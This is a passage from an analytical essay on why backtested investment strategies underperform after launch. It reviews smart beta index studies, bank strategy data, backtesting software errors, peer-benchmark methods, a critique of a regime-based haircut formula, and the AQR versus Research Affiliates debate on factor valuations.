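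Huang and colleagues offer a second argument, which is much weaker evidence than the comparison with older indexes. They contrast the drop of more than 3 points in their indexes with earlier research, which estimated that returns on 12 well-known factors were shrinking by about 0.3 points a year. But the 0.3-point decline accumulates each year, and the midpoint of the average backtest is about nine and a half years before the midpoint of the live record. The same research put the half-life of factor returns at 12.8 years. If the entire backtested alpha of 2.77% had decayed at that rate, it would have fallen to about 1.66%, and this decline would account for roughly a third of the drop.

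**Launch timing.** Sponsors may open funds when a theme has recently done well. The comparison with older indexes also accounts for this, because both indexes benefit when their theme is popular. If sponsors instead picked individual indexes that had just had a good run, the years right before listing should be the best ones, but they were among the weakest. Alpha was 1.51% a year in the last three years before listing, compared with 2.77% for the whole backtest.

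**Fund size.** A large fund can hurt its own strategy because its purchases push prices up and its sales push them down. Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern: performance fell by 4.16 points for the smaller half of funds and 2.28 for the larger half. However, they measured size after listing, and funds that do well tend to grow, so part of this pattern may reflect the effect of performance on size. Two other comparisons avoid most of that problem. Performance fell about as much for indexes with few holdings as for those with many, and only slightly more for indexes with hard-to-trade shares than for the rest.

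Huang and colleagues also repeated the main comparison using only data from after academics had published the relevant factor, and the fall was still 3.02 points.

The remaining explanation is the search for a good backtest, which Huang and colleagues call data mining. They could not observe the backtest trials, so they looked for indexes whose designers had more freedom, or more reason, to search. They counted an index as under high sponsor control if the fund's sponsor built or named it, or if it came out within six months of the fund.

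| Group of indexes | Alpha before listing | Alpha after listing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several factors combined | 4.11% | −0.79% | −4.91 |
| Value or growth only | 1.16% | −0.60% | −1.76 |
| High sponsor control | 3.64% | −0.62% | −4.26 |
| Low sponsor control | 1.51% | −0.18% | −1.69 |
| Smaller sponsors | 3.31% | −0.56% | −3.87 |
| Three largest sponsors | 1.58% | −0.19% | −1.76 |
| Free choice of shares | 3.26% | −0.55% | −3.81 |
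| Built from an established index | 1.88% | −0.25% | −2.13 |
| Tracked by one fund | 3.04% | −0.46% | −3.50 |
| Tracked by several funds | 0.48% | −0.30% | −0.79 |

The middle two columns are more informative than the last one. Across the groups, alpha ranged from 0.5% to 4.1% before listing and from −0.8% to −0.2% after. Groups with more room to search had much better backtests but did no better than the others after listing, as we would expect if the extra performance came from selection. They did slightly worse in all five comparisons, though the differences are small.

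The five comparisons overlap, so they aren't five independent pieces of evidence. Sponsors outside the top three had high control over 73% of their indexes, compared with 28% for the top three, so splitting the funds by sponsor and splitting them by level of control put many of the same funds together.

Huang and colleagues also count a sixth comparison as support, suggesting that volatile returns give a designer more scope for data mining. After listing, alpha fell by 4.48 percentage points for the more volatile half of the indexes and by 1.95 for the less volatile half. But the two halves had nearly the same alpha before listing, 2.73% and 2.81%, and separated only afterwards, to −1.75% and 0.86%. If designers had searched harder among volatile indexes, those indexes should have had higher alpha in the backtests. The result looks more like the effect of a period in which steady shares did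 better than volatile ones, after adjusting for market exposure.

Huang and colleagues give an example of how this process can work. A large index provider, which they don't name, released a value index in 1997 that went years without beating the market. In December 2014 the provider released an "enhanced" version with a much better history, and a fund tracking it listed soon after. The enhanced index then trailed the market.

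### How investors respond to backtests

Designers have good reason to search for a strong backtest, because investors put more money into funds that have one. Huang and colleagues found that funds with a backtested alpha one standard deviation higher took in an additional 6% of their assets per month in their first year. The median fund took in 11% a month. According to Financial Planning's *Vanguard Calls Out ETF Index Providers*, Vanguard's earlier study similarly found that funds tracking new indexes with backfilled data gathered more assets in their first six months.

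Huang, Song and Xiang's *Internet Appendix to "The Smart Beta Mirage"* finds that fund flows followed backtested returns for the first six months after listing. In the next six months, the backtest had little or no influence, and flows followed the fund's actual returns since listing. Investors apparently switch to live data as soon as they have some, though half a year of returns is too short to be much of a guide.

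Chasing performance did not help investors. The 20% of funds with the largest inflows over the previous year earned 0.27 percentage points less in the following month than the 20% with the smallest. Newer funds also charged more. The fund tracking the first momentum index charged 0.15% a year, while later momentum funds charged 0.40% on average and had, if anything, less exposure to momentum.

### Why the estimates differ

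Two other studies of indexes found smaller gaps. Li and West (2017), in *Live from Newport Beach. It's Smart Beta!*, examined 125 US smart beta indexes for Research Affiliates, which designs such indexes. The average index beat the S&P 500 by 2.8% a year in its backtest and by 0.5% a year once live. Morningstar, a fund research company, studied 782 indexes of many kinds. According to ETF Stream, they beat their benchmarks by 1.4% a year over the five years before a fund began tracking them, and by 0.39% a year afterwards.

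| Sample | Standard of comparison | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, 370 indexes | US market | 10.31% | −0.93% | −11.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, 238 US funds | US market, adjusted for β | 2.77% | −0.44% | −3.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, 77 funds elsewhere | Regional market | 3.02% | −0.15% | −3.2 |
| Li and West, 125 US indexes | S&P 500 | 2.8% | 0.5% | −2.3 |
| Morningstar, 782 indexes | Index of the same category | 1.4% | 0.39% | −1.0 |

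Differences in benchmark explain part of the spread. Morningstar compared each index with one for its own category, so a small-company index doesn't look better just because small companies had a good decade. Morningstar's sample is also broader. About 42% of index funds still weighted their holdings by market value in 2022, which leaves a designer fewer alternatives to search over.

Different samples are a likely reason that Li and West found a positive live return and Huang and colleagues a negative one. About 60% of the funds in the later study listed between 2015 and 2018. Li and West published in August 2017 and required a year of live data, so they must have missed most of these newer funds. The benchmark does not explain the difference, because both studies tried the S&P 500 and it made the smart beta funds in the later study look worse.

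The length of the comparison matters a lot, and so does the starting date. Huang and colleagues mainly used the date when the fund listed, but the rules of an index become fixed earlier, when the provider releases it. In the appendix they repeat the test with the release date:

| Years on each side | Change in alpha at fund listing | Change in alpha at index release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.52 | −1.50 |
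| 2 | −0.86 | −2.48 |
| 3 | −1.36 | −2.50 |
| All | −3.22 | −3.90 |

With a three-year window around listing, the fall is 1.36 points, not far from Morningstar's figure. The fall is larger around the release date in every row, because the months between release and listing are already out-of-sample and lower the "before" average when listing is the cutoff. The gap between release and listing averages 36 months, though the median is only five. A very rough estimate from the full-period averages puts the indexes' alpha during the gap at about zero, so most of the decay had happened before any fund existed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that money flowing into the funds ruined the strategies, but it fits a record that benefited from hindsight until the provider published the rules.

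The studies disagree about the years just before launch. Li and West found that outperformance was very strong in the last three years before an index's release and peaked about six months before it, and concluded that providers chase good backtests. In the appendix to the smart beta study, alpha over the last three years before release was 2.34%, lower than the 3.49% for the whole backtest. Both findings can be true if the last few years were good and the earlier ones were even better, but then recent performance would not explain well why providers chose the index.

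Li and West's sample also shows regression to the mean. The index with the best backtest, which held high-dividend shares, beat the S&P 500 by 14.5% a year from 2000 to 2005, but by only 0.4% a year over its first ten live years. The five indexes with the worst backtests had trailed the S&P 500 by 5.1% to 5.7% a year, and all five did better than that in their first live year. Four of the five launched with only a few years of history, so luck could have strongly affected their backtests.

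Huang and colleagues argue that trading costs cannot explain their result, because they used index returns rather than fund returns. Li and West point out that trading can lower an index's returns too. When many funds buy the same share at the close of a rebalancing day, they push up its price. The index adds the share at that inflated price and loses when the price falls back. A backtest contains no such losses, since no funds were tracking the index in those years. However, the effect should be greatest for large funds and thinly traded shares, and the tests of size and liquidity suggest that it was not a major cause.

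### The products that are missing

All these samples leave out some failures. Huang and colleagues first identified 379 smart beta funds but had to drop 141, mostly because they couldn't find the index's history. The missing funds were much smaller than the rest. Because small funds showed a larger fall, Huang and colleagues argue that their estimate of the fall is probably too low.

Banks withdraw many of their strategies. Risk.net's *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* describes a database kept by Clear Alpha, the firm of Suhonen's co-author Lennkh, with 2,434 live products and 1,677 that banks had withdrawn since 2010. Counting currency and leverage versions of the same strategy as one leaves about 300 live strategies and 110 retired ones. The retired strategies had lost 90% of their backtested Sharpe ratio after launch, compared with 73% in the earlier study.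 Weighting the two figures by the numbers of retired and live strategies gives about 78%, so leaving out the retired strategies would understate the typical loss by only about five points. Banks also retire products for reasons unrelated to performance, such as a lack of customers or the cost of tighter rules on benchmarks.

The absence of candidates that never reached the market is a much bigger gap in the data. A provider may test hundreds of indexes and release one, and researchers see only the one released. If they also had data on the rejected indexes, they could check whether the released index did better than the others in later years. If it did, its backtest contained some information despite being inflated. Comparing launched products can measure the inflation but cannot show whether the backtests contained information, because the rejected indexes are missing.

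Mutual fund companies do something similar with real money, called fund incubation. A company starts several small funds privately and opens only the successful ones to the public. Huang and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Evans, which found that incubation harms investors. The funds' track records are real, but the public sees only a selected few, which are too good on average. Incubation takes capital and time, so it usually lasts less than three years. A backtest costs almost nothing to run and can cover decades, and a designer can try thousands of versions in the time it takes to incubate one fund.

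Waiting for a live record would help investors avoid both problems, but providers rarely give them the chance. In Morningstar's sample, the median index had been live for less than four months when a fund began tracking it, and one in six had been live for less than 30 days.

### Errors in the backtesting software

The program that produces a pro-forma record can also make it wrong. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs. They gave each program the same instructions and the same prices, for 30 groups of six large US companies from 2020 to 2024.

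With trading costs set to zero, all five engines gave identical results. With costs included, total returns differed by less than half a percent for 12 of the 15 strategies. Part of the difference came from the trivial choice of whether an engine records the starting value before or after deducting the costs of the first trades. The largest difference was 3.71%, for a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month. This difference built up over five years, so the annual amount is much smaller than the $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio that Yin and colleagues report. Each strategy's Sharpe ratio had the same sign in all five engines.

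Yin and colleagues obtained these results after fixing one popular engine, Backtrader, and excluding others that they could not get to work properly. By default, Backtrader divides the commission rate the user enters by 100. A strategy that sells everything each month and buys new shares trades 24 times its own value in a year. At the study's standard cost of 0.18% per trade, that comes to 4.3% a year, but the unrepaired program would charge about 0.04%. The error would raise the backtested return by more than the whole gap in the smart beta study, and the resulting curve would look normal. Another engine, NautilusTrader, stopped after 62 of the 1,258 trading days without giving a warning.

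Software errors probably did not cause much of the decay in the index studies, because index values leave out commissions. Such errors are a greater risk for strategies that trade frequently and whose backtest results are reported as net of costs. Running the same strategy on a second engine can reveal a software error but not overfitting, because both engines will reproduce the overfit rule's results.

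### What the comparison cannot separate

Every backtest covers earlier years than the live record that follows it, so anything that changed in markets between the two periods will look like an effect of launch. A large sample does not remove this problem if the products launched at about the same time. Most of the smart beta funds opened between 2015 and 2018 and have live records that end in 2019. The live records of the 223 indexes that the 238 funds tracked therefore cover much the same few years, and one bad period for the kinds of shares they overweight would lower returns across the whole group.

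The comparison with older indexes of the same theme removes part of this, but only for the theme in an index's name. A quality or dividend index may also lean towards smaller or cheaper companies. If such companies did well during the backtest and badly afterwards, the index would seem to decay against its benchmark even without overfitting. The designer could also have added that lean because it improved the backtest. The regime and the search would then both have contributed to the decay, and the data cannot show how much is due to each.

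LeCompte cautions that the bank strategies' performance may have fallen partly because markets adapted, as more investors competed for the same profits. A strategy that worked until others copied it would show the same drop after launch as one that never worked.

The evidence for selection in these studies therefore comes mostly from differences between products. Decay was greater for complex bank strategies, for smart beta indexes under the sponsor's control, and for Quantopian algorithms that their authors had backtested many times. A market-wide change would not obviously produce all three patterns, but it could still account for much of the average fall. Measuring how much requires comparing products with similar ones on the same days, as in Liu's study of 1,726 strategies.

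## Comparing strategies with their peers and allowing for the regime at launch

An investor can remove much of the effect of a good or bad market by comparing a strategy with similar strategies over the same days. Suppose a momentum strategy returns 12% in the last year of its backtest, while four other momentum strategies return 14%, 13%, 12% and 9%. The four average 12%, so the strategy's return relative to its peers is zero. In the year after launch it loses 3%, and the others lose 4% on average. Its own return has dropped by 15 percentage points, but its return relative to its peers has risen by one point, so the decay came from momentum strategies in general.

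In a group of n strategies, the peer benchmark for strategy i on a given day is

peer benchmark for i = (sum of the other strategies' returns) / (n − 1)

and the relative return is the strategy's own return minus this average. Statisticians call it a leave-one-out average. Leaving the strategy out matters in small groups, because a strategy that counts towards its own benchmark partly competes with itself. In a group of five, a lead of 5 points over the others would look like a lead of 4.

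### Peer benchmarks for mutual funds

Fund companies already use peer comparisons to set pay. *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* finds that 71% of managers are paid based on their performance against similar funds rather than an index such as the S&P 500.

Hunter, Kandel and colleagues (2014), in *Mutual fund performance evaluation with active peer benchmarks*, gave a statistical reason for comparing funds with their peers. Funds of the same type often make the same bets. If most large-company growth funds hold extra technology shares and those shares do well, the funds will all look skilled for a few years. The group's average return reflects these shared bets, so they don't have to be identified.

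Hunter and colleagues don't simply subtract the peer average, though. They start from a standard model that explains a fund's return by its exposure to four factors (the market, company size, value and momentum). They run the model on the peer average first, and then add the part it leaves unexplained to the model for each fund:

fund return = alpha + exposures × factor returns + λ × unexplained peer return + noise

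The coefficient λ allows funds to differ in how closely they follow their peers, whereas plain subtraction assumes that every fund moves one for one with the group. The factors account for differences in exposure within a group. If most funds in a group have a small exposure to momentum and one has a large exposure, that fund will beat its peers whenever momentum does well, and comparing it with the peer average alone would make this look like the manager's skill.

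They tested the method on US funds without sales charges from 1980 to 2010, in nine groups. Adding the peer term reduced the correlation between the unexplained returns of funds in the same group by a third to a half. It also helped to pick good funds. In eight of the nine groups, the quarter of funds that ranked highest over three years beat the lowest quarter in the following year. Among funds closest to the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, the top quarter earned an alpha of 0.84% a year before expenses. Removing the part that came from strategies common to the group left an alpha of 0.36%, so comparing funds with their peers does not necessarily eliminate evidence of skill.

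The benchmark in that study includes only funds that investors could buy at the start of each month, so it measures what an investor with no skill at choosing funds could have earned by spreading money across all of them. An average of backtests does not measure this, because nobody could have invested in them.

### The sample of bank strategies

Liu applied the leave-one-out average to 1,726 strategies that ten institutions launched between 2009 and 2025. They fall into seven groups, or "buckets": carry, hedging, momentum, value, liquidity, factor and multi-premia. To make the strategies comparable, Liu rescales their returns to a volatility of 10% a year:

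adjusted return = return above cash × 10% / volatility

A strategy that earned 3% with a volatility of 5% gets an adjusted return of 6%. Dividing an adjusted return by 10% gives the Sharpe ratio, which is 0.6 in this case.

The main comparison uses only the last twelve months before launch and the first twelve after. The average adjusted return fell from 4.1% to 1.0%, equivalent to a drop in the Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.10. Returns fell in every asset class, for example from 6.5% to 2.1% for commodities and from 3.4% to −0.1% for currencies. The smallest drop, from 1.9% to 1.1% for interest-rate strategies, could be due to chance.

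Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the licence does not allow the data to be shared. Liu works for Resonanz Capital, the asset manager that supplied the data, though the paper says that Resonanz had no part in the design or analysis and did not review the findings. The ten institutions are anonymous, and two of them supplied 43% of the strategies, so the results may reflect the habits of a few banks. About two-thirds of the strategies launched between 2019 and 2024, so many live records cover the same unusual markets. As in the earlier product studies, strategies that never launched are missing.

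### Whether the backtest still predicts returns against peers

Liu's central test is whether strategies with better pro-forma returns also had better live returns. A coefficient of 1 would mean that a lead in the last year before launch carried over in full, and 0 that it disappeared.

| Measure of live performance | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted return | 0.137 | 0.025 |
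| Return relative to peers | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| Alpha against a market index | 0.025 | 0.012 |

The coefficient falls by 75% with the peer benchmark and by about 81% with the market index. This drop is Liu's main evidence that backtests mostly reflect the regime before launch.

There are several problems with this inference. To begin with, 1 is the wrong standard even for the raw coefficient, because of regression to the mean. One year of returns gives a Sharpe ratio with a standard error of about 1. If true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4, an honest one-year record should carry over by only

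0.4² / (0.4² + 1²) = 0.16/1.16 = 0.14

That is almost exactly the raw coefficient, so a low value does not show that banks overfitted their backtests or launched in a favourable regime. Liu accepts that part of the decay is mechanical, and ran a simulation to estimate how much. In a simplified regression of decay on pro-forma return, the slope was −0.80, and sampling noise alone would have produced a slope between −0.70 and −0.74. The remainder is statistically significant but only about a tenth of the total.

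The fall from 0.137 to 0.034 has another problem, which is that the two numbers seem to be in different units. The formula for the raw outcome scales each return to 10% volatility, while the formula for the peer-relative outcome uses the unscaled return. (The notes to one of the paper's tables describe the relative returns as scaled, so the paper contradicts itself.)

The spread of the results suggests that the formula is right and the notes are wrong. At 10% volatility, chance alone should give one-year returns a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the raw returns have one of 11.7 points. The peer average explains only 7.4% of the daily variation in the typical strategy, so subtracting it should leave about 9.6 points of noise. But the relative returns have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, which makes sense if they are unscaled and the typical strategy has a volatility of around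 6.4%.

If so, the raw coefficient for unscaled returns would be roughly 0.137 × 0.64, or 0.09, with no benchmark subtracted. About half of the drop from 0.137 to 0.034 would then come from the change of units. The coefficient divided by its standard error, which does not depend on the units, falls from 5.5 to 2.6, a drop of 53% compared with 75% for the coefficient itself. Liu's formal test, which rejects equality between the raw coefficient and the one for alpha, has the same problem because alpha also comes from unscaled returns.

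It is also unclear why subtracting the peer average would have much effect. Liu's regressions already compare each strategy only with others launched in the same bucket and year, which have nearly the same peer average apart from differences in launch month. Subtracting almost the same number from all of them cannot change their ranking much. The rest of the drop may have arisen because volatile strategies count for more in unscaled returns, and their pro-forma results may have carried over less.

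One of Liu's robustness tests keeps the live return in the same scaled units and adds the market index's return to the regression as a control. At the six-month horizon, the coefficient rises only from 0.210 to 0.214. If backtests predicted live returns only because they reflected the market, this control should have lowered the coefficient. The result doesn't support the claim that most of the signal is common to the group, but it isn't conclusive, because a single control cannot capture differences in how the strategies respond to the market. Rerunning the raw regression on unscaled returns would show how much of the drop is real.

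### How much of the decline peers share

The average decline is better evidence than these coefficients. On any day, the relative returns of all the strategies in a bucket add up to zero, because the leads of some strategies offset the shortfalls of others. A regime that raises or lowers every return in the bucket by the same amount therefore cancels out.

Yet the strategies did worse relative to their peers after launch. They beat the peer average by about 0.5 points in the year before launch and trailed it by 0.8 points in the year after, for a relative decay of −1.3 points. The standard error would be 0.23 points if the strategies were independent. They are not, but the true standard error would have to be nearly three times as large to make the result doubtful.

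Inflated backtests would produce this pattern. Liu's peer average on each day includes both live strategies and strategies still in their pro-forma period. Suppose backtesting adds 1.3 points to a strategy's return and 60% of its peers are backtests at any time. Backtesting then inflates the peer average by 0.6 × 1.3, or about 0.8 points. The strategy leads its peers by 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5 points before launch and trails them by 0.8 points afterward. The drop at launch is 1.3 points whatever the share of backtests, as long as that share stays about the same over time.

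The raw average decay of 3.1 points is in different units from the 1.3 points left after subtracting the peers. Unscaled using the rough volatility of 6.4%, the raw decay is about 2.0 points, so around two-thirds of it would remain after the subtraction. The median decay goes from −3.5 points, or about −2.2 unscaled, to −0.7, so only a third remains. The peers' share of the decline may therefore be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. That is a substantial role for the regime, but it is not clear that Liu is right to call it the main cause.

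### Launches in hot and cold regimes

If the regime inflates backtests, strategies that launch after a very good year for their bucket should decay more. Liu measures how good that year was with "regime extremity", the peers' average return in the twelve months before launch minus the bucket's long-run average.

When Liu divides the strategies into five equal groups by regime extremity, the coldest group improved by about 0.8 points after launch, while the two hottest lost between 3.5 and 4.5. The overall average does not fit the steady gradient from cold to hot that the paper describes. All strategies together lost 3.1 points, so if the coldest fifth gained 0.8, the other four-fifths must have lost about 4.1 on average. Strategies launched in middling regimes must therefore have done about as badly as those launched in hot ones. The group figures are approximate, but only the coldest group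 appears to have differed much from the rest.

Even a clean gradient would not show that strategies earn less after a hot launch. Suppose two strategies both earn 3% a year in the long run, but one launches after a year in which it made 0% and the other after a year in which it made 6%. If both earn 3% after launch, the first improves by 3 percentage points and the second drops by 3, although their live returns are the same. A hot regime makes the drop larger simply by raising the backtest return. To find out whether live returns are also lower, we would need the average live return of each group, which the paper does not report.

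Liu relies more on a regression of peer-relative decay on regime extremity, which gives a coefficient of 0.716 (standard error 0.124). Liu interprets this as worse relative decay after hot regimes. But decay is live minus pro-forma, so a positive coefficient means less decay after a hot regime.

The sign follows from the definition of relative decay:

relative decay = (live return − peers' live return) − (pro-forma return − peers' pro-forma return)

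The formula for relative decay adds the peers' pro-forma return, and regime extremity is that same return minus a constant for each bucket. Because the regression also holds the strategy's own pro-forma return fixed, each extra point of peer return before launch should raise relative decay by roughly one point through arithmetic alone.

Suppose strategies A and B both made 10% in the year before launch, while A's peers made 8% and B's made 2%. If both strategies match their peers after launch, A loses a lead of 2 percentage points and B loses a lead of 8. A launched in the hotter regime and had less relative decay because its lead was smaller. Liu's stricter version of the test, which uses only live peers, gives 0.827. Liu takes this as confirmation, but it is also closer to 1, the value that this arithmetic alone would produce.

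The regression on raw decay is more useful. Since it too holds the pro-forma return fixed, its coefficient of −0.087 (standard error 0.132) estimates the effect of the regime on the live return. After a year in which the peers did 5 points better than usual, a new strategy is expected to earn only about 0.4 points less. The test is weak because it compares launches in the same bucket and year, when regimes differ little, but it gives no sign that a hot regime leads to poor live returns.

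**Placebo launch dates.** Banks could also wait to launch a strategy until it had performed well. Liu compared each strategy's return over the six months before launch with its return before 999 random dates from the previous three years. The return before the real launch was unusually high, at the 5% level, for 5.3% of strategies. That is about what chance would produce, so the real launch dates did not stand out as peaks. On average, strategies had performed slightly worse before launch than before the random dates.

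Liu argues that banks could still be launching strategies when the whole bucket is at a peak. But each strategy's return includes the effect of its bucket, so this should have raised the signal at least a little. We would also expect this result if banks had fixed some of the rules several months before launch, since the last part of those backtests would already be out of sample. The smart beta indexes in the previous section likewise did worse in the last few years before listing than in the backtest as a whole.

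The test cannot detect overfitting, because a bank that picks the best of a hundred rules gets a record that is inflated throughout, so the months before launch need not look better than the rest.

Many banks launching similar products at the same time could crowd each other out. The number of launches per bucket and year averaged 17.8 and ranged from 1 to 105, but it had no measurable effect on average decay, whether raw or relative to peers. At the six-month horizon, pro-forma leads carried over better in years with many launches, the opposite of what we would expect if crowding destroyed good strategies. But the count is a poor measure of crowding because it doesn't capture how much money each strategy attracted or who else was making the same trades.

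### A haircut that depends on the regime

Liu turns these findings into a formula for the expected live return:

expected live return = 0.137 × pro-forma return − 5 × z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the bucket's return over the past year exceeds its long-run average. The paper's example is a currency carry strategy with a pro-forma return of 12% and a z of 1.5. The formula gives 1.6 − 7.5, or about −6%, so an investor should expect this strategy to lose money.

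The slope of 5 points per standard deviation is far too large. Liu says it reproduces the gap of about four points between the coldest and hottest fifths of launches. If regimes follow a bell curve, those two groups average 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the gap implies a slope of about 1.4. Even a gap of 5.3 points, the most the reported figures allow, would imply a slope of only 1.9. A slope of 5 would require a gap of 14 points.

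The formula also adjusts for the regime twice. The gap between hot and cold launches is a difference in decay, partly caused by hot regimes raising pro-forma returns. Multiplying the pro-forma return by 0.137 already removes 86% of that return, including most of what the regime added.

Using 1.9 instead of 5 changes the forecast in the example from −6% to about −1%, and leaving out the regime term as well gives +1.6%. That is still slightly low, because the formula predicts 0.6% for an average strategy in a normal regime, while the average in the data was 1.0%. About 2% seems a reasonable forecast. This is still a severe haircut on 12%, much larger than the usual 50%, but most of it is due to how little can be inferred from one year of returns.

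The original formula gives an even stranger result when the signs are reversed. It produces an expected return of +6% for a strategy that lost 12% in the year before launch, in a bucket 1.5 standard deviations below normal, so an investor who believed it would buy products with terrible backtests.

Liu also trained a model on the earlier launches to predict which later ones would fail, using their pro-forma returns, risk and other features. For strategies meant to earn returns, failure meant being in the worst quarter for decay. Given a randomly chosen failure and a randomly chosen success, the model rated the failure riskier 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the tenth of strategies it rated riskiest, 76.5% were in the worst quarter.

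A model could match these results without any information about future returns, because strategies with high pro-forma returns tend to show large decay even if their live returns are random. If the two returns were unrelated and followed bell curves with the same spread, ranking the strategies by pro-forma return alone would score about 0.84, and about 77% of the riskiest tenth would fall in the worst quarter for decay. When the model had to predict which of these strategies would lose money, it scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

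Volatility rose after launch for 49% of strategies, downside risk for 50%, and extreme daily losses for 51%. The largest fall from a peak got worse for 54%, but lower average returns alone could explain that. These figures suggest that a backtest is a fairly unbiased guide to risk but a poor guide to return. Liu concludes instead that risk worsens after launch and that investors should take smaller positions. Smaller positions do make sense, but mainly because expected returns are lower.

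### Whether a hot factor is due for a fall

The haircut depends on what happens to the factor's return when a regime ends, which investors were arguing about long before this study. The return could go back to its long-run average, or it could fall below the average for a while. If it goes back to the average, an investor should ignore the regime's contribution to the backtest. If it falls below, the investor should also allow for a period of below-average returns, as in Liu's formula.

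Arnott, Beck and colleagues (2016) take the gloomier view in *How Can "Smart Beta" Go Horribly Wrong?* They work at Research Affiliates, the index designer behind one of the studies in the previous section. A factor can do well because the shares it favours earn more, or because investors pay a higher price for the same earnings and assets. They consider the second kind of gain unlikely to last. They compare it to the US stock market from 1950 to 1999, when shares beat government bonds by almost 7.5% a year. The dividend yield fell from 8% to 1.2% over those years as shares became more expensive. They estimate that the gap would have been 2.5% a year without the changes in valuation.

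To apply this to factors, Arnott and colleagues track the price-to-book ratio (share price divided by the accounting value of the company's assets minus its debts) of the shares a factor buys relative to those it bets against. If the ratio rises, they treat the increase as a one-off gain and subtract it from the factor's return. For example, buying very profitable companies and betting against unprofitable ones returned 4.54% a year over the ten years to September 2015, and 4.15 percentage points of that came from rising valuations.

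Clifford Asness of the fund manager AQR objected in *My Factor Philippic*, calling the claim that rising valuations explain most of the long-run returns of factors other than value "totally without merit". AQR's *A Fanatic is One Who Can't Change his Mind* (2017) gives the reason. The shares in a factor portfolio keep changing, and so do company fundamentals. If a momentum portfolio sells a share at twice its book value and buys another at three times, the portfolio's price-to-book ratio rises by half, but the investor has not earned anything. Subtracting that increase from the return would be a mistake.

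Arnott and colleagues partly allow for this. Besides the full subtraction, they report a milder version, which uses a regression to subtract only a fraction of the change in valuation. The table averages their results for the five factors other than value:

| Period | Average return | After the milder adjustment | After the full subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years to September 2015 | 2.19% | 1.26% | 0.13% |
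| January 1967 to September 2015 | 2.20% | 1.88% | 1.53% |

Over nearly 49 years, rising valuations account for 14% of the average return with the milder adjustment and 31% with the full one. Over ten years, they account for 42% and 94%, respectively. Asness therefore seems to be right about the long run, at least for the average factor, because even the full adjustment, which overstates the effect for portfolios that change quickly, leaves most of the return.

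For investment products, the ten-year figures are more relevant. AQR accepts that changes in valuation can distort a backtest that is short, ends at an extreme, or covers a factor whose holdings change slowly. It gives less than 20 years as an example of a short backtest, and most of the bank strategies have a shorter pro-forma history than that. The adjustment should be most useful for slow strategies such as value and least useful for momentum.

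The two firms also disagree about how far valuations can guide the timing of investments. Research Affiliates' *Timing Smart Beta Strategies* tests eight factors from 1977 to August 2016. Each year, one imaginary investor buys the three with the best past returns and another buys the three with the worst, measured over several periods of up to ten years:

| Factors held | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
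|---|---|---|
| Three best past performers | 1.2% | 0.14 |
| All eight equally | 2.4% | 0.52 |
| Three worst past performers | 3.3% | 0.39 |

Chasing performance did badly on both return and Sharpe ratio. Buying the three losing factors returned more than holding all eight, but with a lower Sharpe ratio, because a portfolio of three is less diversified. Research Affiliates itself recommends this kind of timing only in moderation.

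AQR's *Factor Timing is Hard* (2017) objects that buying cheap factors is largely another way of holding the value factor, so investors who already own value gain little from it. LeCompte's summary of Asness's tests, on data from 1968 to early 2016, makes the same point. Research Affiliates replies that most of the difference between buying losers and buying winners remains after adjusting for value and other factors. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because much of the difference comes from how badly the winners did, and an investor who holds all the factors doesn't chase winners. AQR also objects that Research Affiliates made this adjustment using a crude measure of value with out-of-date prices, which would make timing look more distinct from value than it is.

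The data may be too thin to settle whether valuations predict returns. Research Affiliates often tests this over five-year horizons, and 49 years contain fewer than ten separate five-year periods. AQR adds that five-year forecasts make no sense for momentum, because its holdings change completely long before the five years are up.

The disagreement matters less to someone considering a new product, because both firms warn against buying whatever has done best over the past few years, and a launch after a hot regime makes it easy to do that. Financial Advisor's *Smart Beta War Rages On* reports that Arnott also thinks it dangerous to pile into cheap factors and shun the rest. The firms disagree about how strong the reversal is, but neither's evidence supports a figure close to 5 points per standard deviation. In the Research Affiliates test, the three best performers earned 1.2 points less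 than the average factor. The top three of eight draws from a bell curve average about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the penalty was around 1.3 points per standard deviation. The test measures past performance differently from Liu's formula, so the comparison is rough, but this estimate is close to the 1.4 to 1.9 points derived from the gap between cold and hot launches.

### When peers are a poor standard

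A peer benchmark fails when all the peers are backtests. If ten banks each launch the best of a hundred carry rules, all ten backtests overstate performance by a similar amount. None stands out, so an investor may conclude that each record is normal for carry. After launch, comparing a live strategy with rivals that have only backtests makes a sound strategy look bad. Liu repeated the main regressions with only live strategies as peers and the coefficients barely changed, but a new kind of product may have no live peers.

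Peer comparisons can also mislead when banks copy each other. If one bank adds a filter because it improved the backtest and others adopt it, they all overfit to the same chance pattern in the historical data. Their returns then fall together after launch, and in a peer comparison the fall looks like an effect of the regime. The decline that peers share is therefore an upper limit on the regime's effect.

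The peers may also have little in common. In Liu's data, the typical correlation between a strategy's daily return and its peer average is about 0.27. A carry bucket can contain strategies in currencies, bonds and commodities, so subtracting the bucket's return from a currency strategy's return may mostly add noise. Strategies in a narrower group would be more alike, but there would be fewer of them, so luck would affect the group's average more.

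Comparing a strategy with its peers, even in a perfect peer group, does not show whether the whole group is worth owning. If a factor permanently stops working, every strategy that depends on it will look normal beside the others. Peer comparison is useful for choosing between two carry strategies, but an investor deciding whether to own carry at all needs to know what carry earns.

Hedges need a different standard. Suppose that one hedge loses 3% in a calm year and gains 25% in a crash, while its only peer loses 1% and gains 2%. A peer comparison in a calm year would favour the second hedge by 2 points, although it offers almost no protection. Liu likewise argues that the smaller raw decay of the hedging strategies in the sample does not show that they work. Judging them would require their returns on days when shares fell sharply or volatility jumped, and a short live record may not contain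 any such days.

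## Published stock-market predictors before and after publication

Most investment products go on sale soon after their designers stop looking at the data, so it is hard to separate the effect of overfitting on later returns from the effect of investors' money. The two are easier to separate in academic research, because papers reporting that some feature of companies predicts their share returns usually use data that end several years before publication. Returns in those years are out of sample, but few investors know about the result yet, so a fall in returns points to selection or overfitting. A further fall after publication suggests that people have started trading on the result.

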